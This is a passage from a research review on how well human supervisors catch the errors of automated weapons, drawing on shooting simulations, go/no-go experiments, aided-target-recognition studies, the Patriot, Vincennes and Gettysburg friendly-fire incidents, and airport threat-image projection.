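| Dell’Acqua | Less often with the better AI | Effort fell as quality rose |

None of these experiments isolated the effect of rarity at failure rates as low as a reliable weapon's. The experiments with one or two failures gave every participant the same number of failures, so they can't show how many more people would have caught a failure if failures had been common. Most of the experiments that varied the failure rate used machines that were wrong at least one time in 20. Bailey's dissertation comes closest, but the participants' trust changed along with the reliability.

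The effect of workload is the best supported. In the 1993 and 2019 experiments, which both varied workload separately from reliability, people caught fewer failures when they had more to do. An armed force could give supervisors fewer other duties without first settling how the rarity of errors affects detection.

The effect of time spent monitoring is hard to separate from the effect of rare failures. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants met a single failure either early or late in the session. Those who met it late had been watching for longer, but they had also seen the machine work perfectly for longer, which gave them good reason to expect no failure. The decline could therefore come from tiredness, growing trust or both. The people who monitored only the complex display saw an equally long perfect run and did not get worse, so a perfect run of up to half an hour is not enough to cause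 the decline by itself.

Trust is even harder to control for, since people trust automation partly because it rarely fails. Holding trust constant would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Forecasting a supervisor's catch rate doesn't require knowing whether rarity acts through trust or more directly, but choosing a remedy does, because persuading supervisors to distrust the weapon would help only to the extent that trust is the cause.

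Researchers could separate the effect of trust from the effect of rarity by showing two groups identical feeds with identical errors and telling only one group that the machine has an excellent record. Any difference in detection would come from trust. A second comparison could give both groups the same description but different error rates. This would show the effect of rarity, at least until participants worked out the true rate. Both comparisons would need to count wrong vetoes as well as errors caught.

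Researchers can test how well people catch rare errors without showing each volunteer thousands of cases. In the 2021 experiment, each participant saw only one false alarm, so about 49 hours of watching produced 73 attempts to catch one. The same design could test much rarer errors if enough people took part and most of them saw no errors during their watch.

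## Simulated shooting and aided targeting

In most automation experiments, people overlook a machine's mistake on a gauge or a video feed, whereas volunteers in shooting simulations hold the gun themselves and make the mistake of shooting someone on their own side. The task closely resembles one form of supervision. After a long run of correct shots, the volunteer has to hold fire, much as a supervisor who has approved hundreds of attacks has to withhold approval from a wrong one.

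### Friends among foes

Kyle Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, had eight students clear one floor of a building with guns that emitted infrared light. Nine people waited in separate areas and pointed guns at the student for a second before firing. Those wearing hats were foes and the rest were friends. Each student cleared the floor four times with 11% foes, four times with 50% and four times with 89%.

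The students shot friends at about the same low rate when foes made up 11% or 50% of encounters, but much more often when foes made up 89%. The size of the increase is very uncertain because each student had 36 encounters per condition, and so met only about four friends in the 89% condition. The researchers also excluded one student as an extreme outlier, which left seven students and about 28 encounters with friends in that condition.

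*Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013) reports a less realistic experiment with firmer numbers. Thirteen adults with little firearms experience stood in a hallway and aimed at a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds, an armed assistant in a balaclava stepped into view for about a second and a half. The assistant's cap faced backwards for a foe and forwards for a friend. Each volunteer did one 12-minute session with 89% foes and another with 11%.

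| | 89% foes | 11% foes |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shot | 33% | 1% |
| Foes not shot | 1% | 1% |
| Average time to shoot a foe | 1.11 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

When most of the people who appeared were foes, the volunteers fired about a seventh of a second sooner and shot a third of the friends. Volunteers who fired faster tended to shoot more friends (a correlation of −0.64), so they were trading accuracy for speed.

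Rarity alone can't explain these results. Volunteers missed only 1% of the rare foes in one session, although those foes were exactly as rare as the rare friends in the other session and stood in the same doorway for the same time. The difference is that a rare foe required an action, while a rare friend required the volunteer to hold back an action that had been right almost every time.

The volunteers were not soldiers, and shooting a friend had no consequences for them. They also had to be quick, and nobody told them about their mistakes until the end. A third is therefore a poor estimate of how often soldiers would shoot their own side, but the comparison between the two sessions is informative because the same people did both.

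### The go/no-go task and the dispute over its errors

Both experiments were modelled on the Sustained Attention to Response Task, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to measure attention in people with brain injuries. Digits from 1 to 9 flash for a quarter of a second each, a little over a second apart, and people press a key for every digit except 3. The digits that require a press are "go" trials, about 89% of the total, and the 3s are "no-go" trials. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016) reports that people usually press wrongly on 30% to 50% of the 3s. The 13 volunteers from the hallway, who pulled the trigger of the same gun instead of pressing a key, responded wrongly on 55%.

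Psychologists disagree about why. One group thinks the monotony makes people's minds wander until they stop noticing which digit is on the screen and press automatically. The other thinks people see the 3 but have already prepared to press and can't stop in time, or have chosen to answer fast because speed helps on nine trials out of ten.

The 2016 experiment compared these explanations by changing the share of go trials from 50% to 95%. Volunteers saw pictures of two military robots and had to press for only one of them. As go trials became more common, people pressed faster and made more wrong presses, but they also reported more thoughts about the task. If their minds had been wandering, they should have reported fewer. The timing of the questions weakens this evidence, because people answered them after each block, and someone who has just made a string of obvious mistakes will naturally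 report having thought about their performance.

Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, tried to rule out mind wandering more directly. They showed each digit for only a twentieth of a second and then covered it with a pattern, so waiting before answering should not help a person whose mind had wandered, because there would be no digit left to look at. Yet people who had to wait until 0.45 seconds after the digit appeared pressed wrongly on 26% of the 3s, compared with 38% for people who could answer at once. The delay made their criterion for pressing stricter and had no clear effect on their sensitivity.

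Bedi and colleagues also reversed the task, so that people pressed only for the 3. Wrong presses fell below 1%, but that is weak evidence about mind wandering, since a distracted person in the reversed task would fail to press. The hallway volunteers' own computer test is more useful, because they missed almost none of the 3s when they had to press for them. If their minds had wandered enough to overlook half of the 3s in the original version, they should have overlooked many in the reversed one. Supporters of the mind-wandering explanation can reply that constant pressing makes people's minds wander, and that the reversed task removes it.

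Most errors in these fast tasks probably occur because people fail to stop a response they have already prepared. In an earlier study that the 2016 paper cites, people were aware of 99.1% of their wrong presses, so a supervisor could often cancel a hasty approval if the weapon can still abort the attack. None of these experiments tested the long waits between engagements, when mind wandering may matter more.

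The remedy depends on the explanation. Breaks and shorter shifts help if the supervisor's mind is wandering, but a prepared response calls for an "approve" control that is slower or more awkward to use. In earlier experiments by Head and Helton, people made fewer wrong presses when they had to move a mouse pointer to the object before clicking. Wilson, de Joux and colleagues likewise found that a longer movement weakens the prepared response (*Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program*). Wilson warns in a doctoral thesis, *Friendly fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), that automated weapons may make failures to hold back more common by making it physically easier to fire. Wilson also concludes that stress makes holding back harder, and that errors climb steeply once foes make up more than two-thirds of the people a soldier meets.

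Extra mental work has less predictable effects. *Real life does not always get in the way* (Edgar, 2020) contrasts two experiments that used the same memory task. In a shooting simulation, the memory task did not increase friendly fire but made people worse at hitting real threats. In a go/no-go task, the memory task increased wrong presses. *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people who find it hard to stop themselves shoot more unarmed civilians in simulations, and that training can reduce these errors.

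### Which mistakes each default favours

In the approve form, a supervisor is in the same position as a volunteer who meets mostly foes. The correct response is almost always to press "approve", and only rarely to withhold it. In the veto form, the supervisor should almost always do nothing and only rarely step in.

| | Approve form | Veto form |
|---|---|---|
| Usual act | Press "approve" | Do nothing |
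| Correct act when the weapon is wrong | Withhold approval | Press "stop" |
| If the supervisor follows the habit | Error missed | Error missed |
| If the supervisor doesn't respond at all | Weapon holds fire, even when it is right | Error missed |
| Closest result from the hallway | 33% of rare friends shot | 1% of rare foes missed |

Habit leads to missed errors under both defaults, through a hasty press in one and inaction in the other.

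The hallway results favour the veto form, which ARI says turns into rubber-stamping. But they probably overstate how well it catches errors, because the rare foe carried a gun and appeared in a known place, on a regular schedule, about once every 36 seconds. When Becker and colleagues had people watch drifting shapes and respond only to a target, people found just 37% of the rare targets. So the catch rate under the veto form depends greatly on how noticeable the error is.

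The veto form may also make people passive. Ray and Witchel (2026), in *The Passive Strategy During a Sustained Attention to Responses Task (SART)*, tested 103 people online, varying the share of digits that required a key press. When only 4% did, people were slowest to press and most often failed to press when they should have, although slower responses are usually more accurate. They also rated this condition the most passive. A supervisor who is slow to veto a fast weapon may be too late to stop it.

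The hallway results may also exaggerate the weakness of the approve form. Volunteers fired roughly every four seconds, whereas a drone operator might approve one attack an hour, and that slow a pace probably doesn't build the same readiness to press. The problem is more likely when one person approves targets for several drones, or when a ship is under attack. A "reject" button would give the supervisor something to press when the weapon is wrong, but it might not break the habit. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers had two keys to choose from and still seem to have pressed their usual one by mistake.

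An invented example shows how habit can outweigh the advantage that the approve form has when supervisors are distracted. Suppose a supervisor is too distracted to respond to one engagement in ten, and stops 80% of errors in the rest. The catch rate is 72% under the veto form and 82% under the approve form, because the approve form also makes the weapon hold fire when the supervisor doesn't respond. If habit then leads the supervisor to approve a quarter of the errors they would otherwise have stopped, the approve form's catch rate drops to 64%, below that of the veto form.

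The protection against distraction also holds back many correct attacks. If the weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements, then over those 1,000 the approve form prevents an extra tenth of an error and holds back about 100 correct attacks because the supervisor didn't respond. That is about 1,000 correct attacks held back for each additional error stopped, which is acceptable only if the weapon can wait.

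None of these experiments asked people to supervise the same weapon under both defaults, firing only if approved and firing unless vetoed. The evidence on habitual approval comes from people pulling triggers or pressing keys at high speed, and the evidence on failure to veto comes from similar tasks and from letter searches. This evidence supports adding a delay before approval can take effect, where there is time for one, more strongly than it supports choosing one default over the other.

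### Aids that mark targets for soldiers

Armies are developing software that draws a box around possible targets in a soldier's headset or on a vehicle's display. A soldier using this software does part of a supervisor's job by deciding whether to shoot at what the software has marked.

In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers click on tanks in pictures of grassland while an aid placed tank icons above some objects. The aid's errors were tanks without icons for one group and houses with icons for the other. Its reliability varied between 25% and 100%, and each person also searched some pictures without the aid.

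False marks did much more harm than unmarked tanks, which people usually found by searching for longer. People whose aid falsely marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss real tanks as people whose aid left tanks unmarked, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a fairly small share of false marks made people miss more tanks than they did with no aid. As false marks became more common, people spent less time on each picture, as if they had given up.

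Part of this may be due to rarity, since people might be more likely to miss tanks when there are fewer of them. At the lowest reliability, the group with false marks saw 27 marked houses and only nine tanks, while the other group always had 36 tanks to find. The researchers also conclude that people accepted false marks more readily as these became more common, which would be the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. But they measured the share of clicks that landed on the wrong object, which can rise just because there are more marked houses to click on.

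False marks worsened performance most when objects were distant and people could not easily check the marks. Yet both groups trusted their aids about equally, so people seem not to have noticed how much the false marks worsened their performance.

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), false marks had less effect on trained soldiers. Forty active-duty soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality and used camouflage to judge whether a walking soldier was a friend or an enemy. The aid surrounded the walking soldier with a yellow box or a soft glow, and it had a one-in-three chance of wrongly marking each civilian. A third condition had no aid. Neither style of marking had much effect on how well the participants told friend from enemy or on whether they noticed a civilian in a nearby window.

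The aid could do little to mislead the soldiers, because it showed where a target was but not which side it was on. Camouflage affected their accuracy far more. They were wrong 7% of the time when the target's pattern was clear and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was an almost even blend of the two sides' patterns.

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) then added an estimate of how likely the walking soldier was to be an enemy, shown as a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate became more accurate as he came closer. They analysed data from 29 active-duty soldiers.

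With only a box, the participants were cautious about calling a clearly patterned soldier an enemy. When he started far away, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the ten dots, 33% of the "enemy" answers were wrong, and the caution disappeared. When he started nearby, the caution remained even with the dots. So people seem to have relied on the machine most at long range, where its estimate was least accurate. The plausible ranges for the two "enemy" figures overlap, so the study needs repeating with more people. If the pattern holds, an uncertain label could do the most harm to supervisors who have only a distant, grainy picture.

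In the Australian Army study *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked officer cadets to act as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. In short videos, a person appeared holding a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The software's label was correct, incorrect or absent. Fifty-four cadets saw clear videos and another 27 saw darkened, blurred ones.

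The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets shot the right people. In one set of clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision about an armed person in uniform was 94% whether the label was right or wrong. The blurred round was too small to show much, and even the gap between its estimates of 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label could have been due to chance.

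The object in the person's hands had a much larger effect. When the label was wrong, replacing the rifle with a camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94% to 32% in the clear videos and from 87% to 20% in the blurred ones. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. A weapon's classifier might well make the same mistake. About half of the labels the cadets saw were wrong, so the study couldn't test whether they would follow a label they had learned to trust.

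### Making a machine's errors rarer

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, varied how often simulated software made errors. Online workers judged whether a picture of ten letters contained a T. The other letters resembled Ls. The software drew a box around the letter it identified as a T, but it sometimes boxed an L, left a T unmarked, or did both in the same picture.

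A boxed L more closely resembles a weapon's misidentification, while an unmarked T is more like evidence outside the marked area. The table shows how often people overruled the software at the three accuracy levels that Matzen and colleagues used most. The first two columns of results come from 208 workers with a record of careful work, who saw a mixture of errors. The last column comes from less strictly selected workers, whose software made only one kind of error.

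| Software's accuracy | Boxed Ls rejected, careful workers | Unmarked Ts found, careful workers | Boxed Ls rejected, other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 78% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 74% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 64% |

The careful workers rejected fewer boxed Ls when the software was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate, even though they only had to look at one letter to check each box. People who worked without software found about 74% of the Ts, while the careful workers found a smaller share of the Ts that the software had left unmarked. More accurate software still improved overall results, because it made fewer errors for people to overlook.

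Among the other workers, much of the fall seems to have come from people who had almost stopped checking. Five of the roughly 30 people using 70% accurate software accepted all or nearly all of the boxed Ls, as did 11 of the roughly 30 using 90% accurate software. If supervisors differ in the same way, planners would gain more from finding those who have stopped checking than from making everyone slightly more careful.

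However, the link between accuracy and missed errors was inconsistent. The decline in the last column could be due to chance. In a later experiment, workers with ordinary instructions rejected 41% of boxed Ls when the software was 70% accurate and 55% when it was 90% accurate. Many of these workers checked so little at every accuracy level that an effect of rarity would have been hard to see. Asking workers to watch for any kind of software error made them reject more boxed Ls than asking them only to classify the pictures correctly.

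None of these experiments varied the rate of misidentified targets at levels close to those of a reliable autonomous weapon. Even the most accurate software in Matzen and colleagues' experiments put the box in the wrong place in about one of every 18 pictures it marked. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements would give its supervisor a wrong target less than one-fiftieth as often.

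## Combat investigations of misidentified targets

The soldiers who ran US Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were supervising a real weapon that sometimes chose the wrong target. They shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, studied these incidents alongside the system's successes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, described an assessment by the Army Research Laboratory, where he worked as a psychologist. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the people who use them.)

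### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each attack, which is the approve form of supervision. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which is the veto form. The batteries in Iraq operated largely automatically. They were deployed to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

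On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio query, had failed. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad, and its rules for firing in self-defence were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria. According to FlightGlobal, the identification equipment appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The battery was operating on its own, without the communications that might have given it a wider view of the airspace.

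The soldiers therefore had a track labelled as a missile coming towards them and no friendly reply to contradict it. Hawley puts their decision time at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about one minute, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute might have been enough to question the label, but the crew was working alone and had few people to ask.

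Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but hit a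 US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

The standby rule came close to requiring the crews' approval before the system fired, but they gave that approval through a launcher setting that people also used for another purpose. Closer attention to the aircraft's symbol might not have helped either. According to official summaries, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's fuller account, however, the system was tracking a missile that didn't exist and the jet was simply nearby, so a supervisor would have had to question whether there was a missile.

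### 18% of engagements, or one in 20,000 flights

Hawley reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board compared the same incidents with about 41,000 coalition flights. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000 only because one is per engagement and the other is per flight.

| What is counted | Errors | Total | Share |
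|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| The same, plus the F-16 incident | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Coalition flights | 2 | about 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Possible sightings of a friendly aircraft by a Patriot unit | 2 | millions | about one in a million, or less |

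The 25% figure comes from Ding, who counts a radar lock-on as an engagement even though Patriot did not fire. The last row uses the Board's estimate that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in total. The Board points out that with so many observations, even a very improbable failure is likely to happen.

The row that gives the prevalence of errors depends on what a crew reviewed. For a crew that looked only at the objects Patriot proposed to attack, errors were common. The closest figure is 18%, but it rests on only two errors, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. For a crew that checked every aircraft crossing the screen, errors were extremely rare.

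Neither figure describes a crew's experience before its error. The 11 engagements were spread over up to 40 US units, so most crews never fired at anything, and no crew can have watched hundreds of correct attacks. Crews spent most of their time waiting, and Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

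The crews' belief that Patriot was reliable came from their training. The Board found that the Army had taught operators to trust the system's software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Such training could have made the crews demand more evidence before deciding that the system had made an error, just as viewers of blood-cell pictures did after being told that blast cells were rare.

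The formulas for an ideal supervisor show how much such a belief can matter. Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 2 and considers a missed error and a wrong veto equally bad, as one might when the weapon reports a missile heading for the supervisor's own battery. This supervisor would stop about 60% of the errors if they knew that 2 in 11 proposed attacks were wrong, but fewer than 1% if they believed that only 1 in 1,000 was wrong. The crews could not have known the 2-in-11 figure, which became available only after the war, but they might have trusted the weapon less if the Army had told them the results of its own tests.

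Even so, the shootdowns are weak evidence of a low-prevalence effect. No comparable crews faced frequent errors, so there is no baseline for judging whether rarity made a difference. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time, received no friendly reply from the aircraft, and was operating under rules that permitted the shot. Those conditions could explain the loss without any effect of rarity, and perhaps an alert and sceptical crew would have fired too. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

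### Hawley's account of the crews

Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team agreed that the crews relied too much on the system, but traced this to decisions others had made years earlier.

Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crews, without checking whether people could do it. Several operational tests then showed that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not teach crews about it. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 left the Army with a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also reduced its crews' experience and training, and the official inquiry later criticised that training for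 relying on rote drills.

Patriot operators learned to trust the system before the war began, and in Hawley's view they did what the Army had taught them. In most automation-monitoring experiments, by contrast, volunteers become complacent as they gain experience with a reliable machine.

Hawley warned about the risks of automating air defence in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist from the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley claims only that research can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, not how many or when. His team's account can't show how closely anyone was watching the screen. It relied on documents, interviews and observation of later training, and Vane had asked for an explanation of how the Army got into this position, not another reconstruction of what each operator did.

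### Remedies and later tests

The team recommended giving operators effective control over firing decisions and making crews much more expert. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent before Patriot attacks. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby and avoids the ambiguity that contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees how to query the system's classifications.

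Hawley wanted crews to practise on difficult cases that would teach them when to doubt the machine. A demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit went well, and units could buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. The Army also kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient, although research suggests that it takes several years to reach even a basic professional standard in such work.

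In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer handle firing decisions. Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached their training goals beforehand, so the test was not a fair trial of his approach. But in 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. By then he doubted whether any training could make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called it unreasonable to expect this.

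He did not conclude that armies should give up such weapons. People would be overwhelmed trying to approve every shot against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and during such an attack an operator who trusts the system too little can be as dangerous as one who trusts it too much.

### Explanations from software and acquisition

Ding places more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements first, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the software near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this is why known faults in Patriot went uncorrected. Tests had shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification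 equipment after it performed poorly in many exercises.

Hawley agrees with much of this, and Ding draws heavily on his work. They disagree about how much the risk would have fallen with better crews. Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have reduced it substantially, because they had too little time and information to overrule the system. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, was more hopeful. He told SpaceNews that operators trusted Patriot's choices too much and could probably have more say without adding much delay.

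The Tornado case fits Ding's view better. The crew had a missile label, no friendly reply and ten seconds to decide, so it had very little ability to tell real missiles from false ones. More suspicion would have led it to reject real missiles about as readily as false ones. The F/A-18 case is harder to judge. An Army board decided that the officer at headquarters had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers the board's judgment an obvious case of hindsight bias.

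Ding's wider evidence isn't enough to determine how many accidents a different software development method would prevent. He examines three accidents involving software built by the waterfall method and one success, a flight-planning program. The Air Force improved that program with constant feedback from users during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Planning flights is a different task from identifying targets, and a fair comparison would also include waterfall systems that had no accidents.

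One of his cases shows that giving people more control can also fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system supplied accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. The display made the data easy to misread, in part because it did not show how fast altitude was changing, although an engineer had argued for adding that during development. By one reconstruction, Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone, and the number the crew had been using now belonged to a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier.

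### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carried a newer version of Aegis, fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea in December 2024. The F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. Another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

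The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". People on the ship then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. It is unclear from news accounts whether software or a sailor first identified the jets as missiles, but the captain decided to fire. Automation contributed mainly by failing to recognise the jets as friendly, so the case is not a clear example of a supervisor letting a weapon's choice go ahead.

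The failure was also not rare. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that sailors told investigators the ship's friend-or-foe equipment broke down frequently, and that the data link that shared aircraft positions had failed several times in the preceding hours and days. Yet those on duty did not know that the identification equipment was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a shift change had just brought in new operators. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working. The operators underestimated the risk of failure because nobody had told them about the earlier faults, and a handover note might have helped them more than vigilance training.

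Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, people in the carrier's strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to the investigation quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The staff's first sign of trouble came when the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had called a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The additional people on the staff did find the error, but too late, and the warning did not lead to action.

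Other factors also contributed. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and it had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The crew also had good reason to expect missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official who said that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time. If those four and the two jets were the only engagements, a third of the engagements were mistaken. As with Patriot, errors made up a large share of engagements even though the strike group attacked only a small fraction of the friendly aircraft that flew past.

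The Navy later found that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet. Since the incident, it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software. It has also introduced 15 training initiatives, a Navy officer told TWZ.

### The missing record of caught errors

Combat records can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they seldom include the errors that crews caught. The table shows what can be learned from the published figures for the US Patriot units about the four possible outcomes of a review.

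| | Crew stopped the attack | Crew let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot had chosen a wrong target | Unknown | 2 |
| Patriot was correct | 0 known | 9 |

The two shootdowns are compatible with the crews having stopped no wrong attacks, a catch rate of zero, or 18 of them, a catch rate of 90%. The share of wrong targets among all of Patriot's proposals is also uncertain, because the 18% figure covers only attacks that went ahead. If the crews stopped 18 wrong attacks, 20 of the 29 proposed targets were wrong, or 69%.

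The bottom row is a little more informative. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot units engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so the crews wrongly vetoed none of those attacks. This fits crews who hardly ever overrule the weapon, but nine cases are too few to distinguish them from crews who wrongly stop one correct attack in ten.

A shootdown leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry, but a crew that holds fire may never learn whether its target was friendly. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" with Patriot in 1991 but gives no count. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. Someone may have caught that error, or the engagement may have ended for another reason. Pilots' complaints about Patriot lock-ons are some evidence of close calls, but a radar can lock on to an aircraft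 without anyone proposing to attack it.

The causes of the publicly known errors are hard to separate. The Defense Science Board said that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. The loss of the Tornado resulted from a combination of a broken identification system, loose software criteria, permissive rules and an isolated crew. Correcting any one of these might have saved the aircraft, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of the blame to inattention. Investigators also have institutional reasons to examine some causes more than others. Ding notes that military operators usually staff the inquiries and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis.

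Armed forces could improve the record by logging every attack that a weapon proposes, the supervisor's decision and what the object turned out to be. The object's true identity would be the hardest to obtain, especially if nobody attacked it. Without it, a log would show how often supervisors overrule the weapon but not how often they are right to do so.

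## Trials of planting known errors among real cases

Planting errors can measure the catch rate, which combat records can't supply. The organisers insert cases they know to be wrong among the real ones, so they can see at once whether the supervisor catches them. Planting also means the supervisor encounters errors more often, which might reduce the low-prevalence effect. Airports have planted false threats among real baggage for years.

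### False threats in real bags

The airport method is called threat image projection. The software stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. Occasionally, as a real bag passes through the machine, the software picks one of these images, chooses a position and angle, and merges it with the image of the bag. The screener then decides whether the bag contains a threat. If the screener reports the false threat, the screen immediately shows that it was fictional. The software records each response, and managers calculate the share of false threats each screener found.

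US officers who find less than a target percentage of the planted images in a month must take remedial training, according to GAO, which notes that the percentage is secret. Under EU rules, screeners who score below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The TSA also uses the scores to maintain its image library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone finds with a harder one, and reassess an image that officers often miss, in case it is unrealistically hard.

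Some evidence suggests that the method improves detection as well as measuring it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, such as training or staffing, and outsiders can't easily check because the system's performance data are secret.

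The false threats also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a study in which 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 images from the airport's own machines and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had put the threat in a bag or suitcase.

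The researchers conclude that the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. Screeners might start looking for signs of image editing instead of for weapons. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more of the false threats also do better on a certification test.

A system for planting errors needs upkeep too. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no results in the 2013 fiscal year. Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the projection software, so the TSA left the software switched off for an extended period. GAO reported that the TSA issued new procedures in October 2016 for running the system and collecting results. An armed force could have the same trouble whenever it upgrades a weapon, which is when it most needs to know whether supervisors can catch the new version's errors.

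### Bursts of common targets

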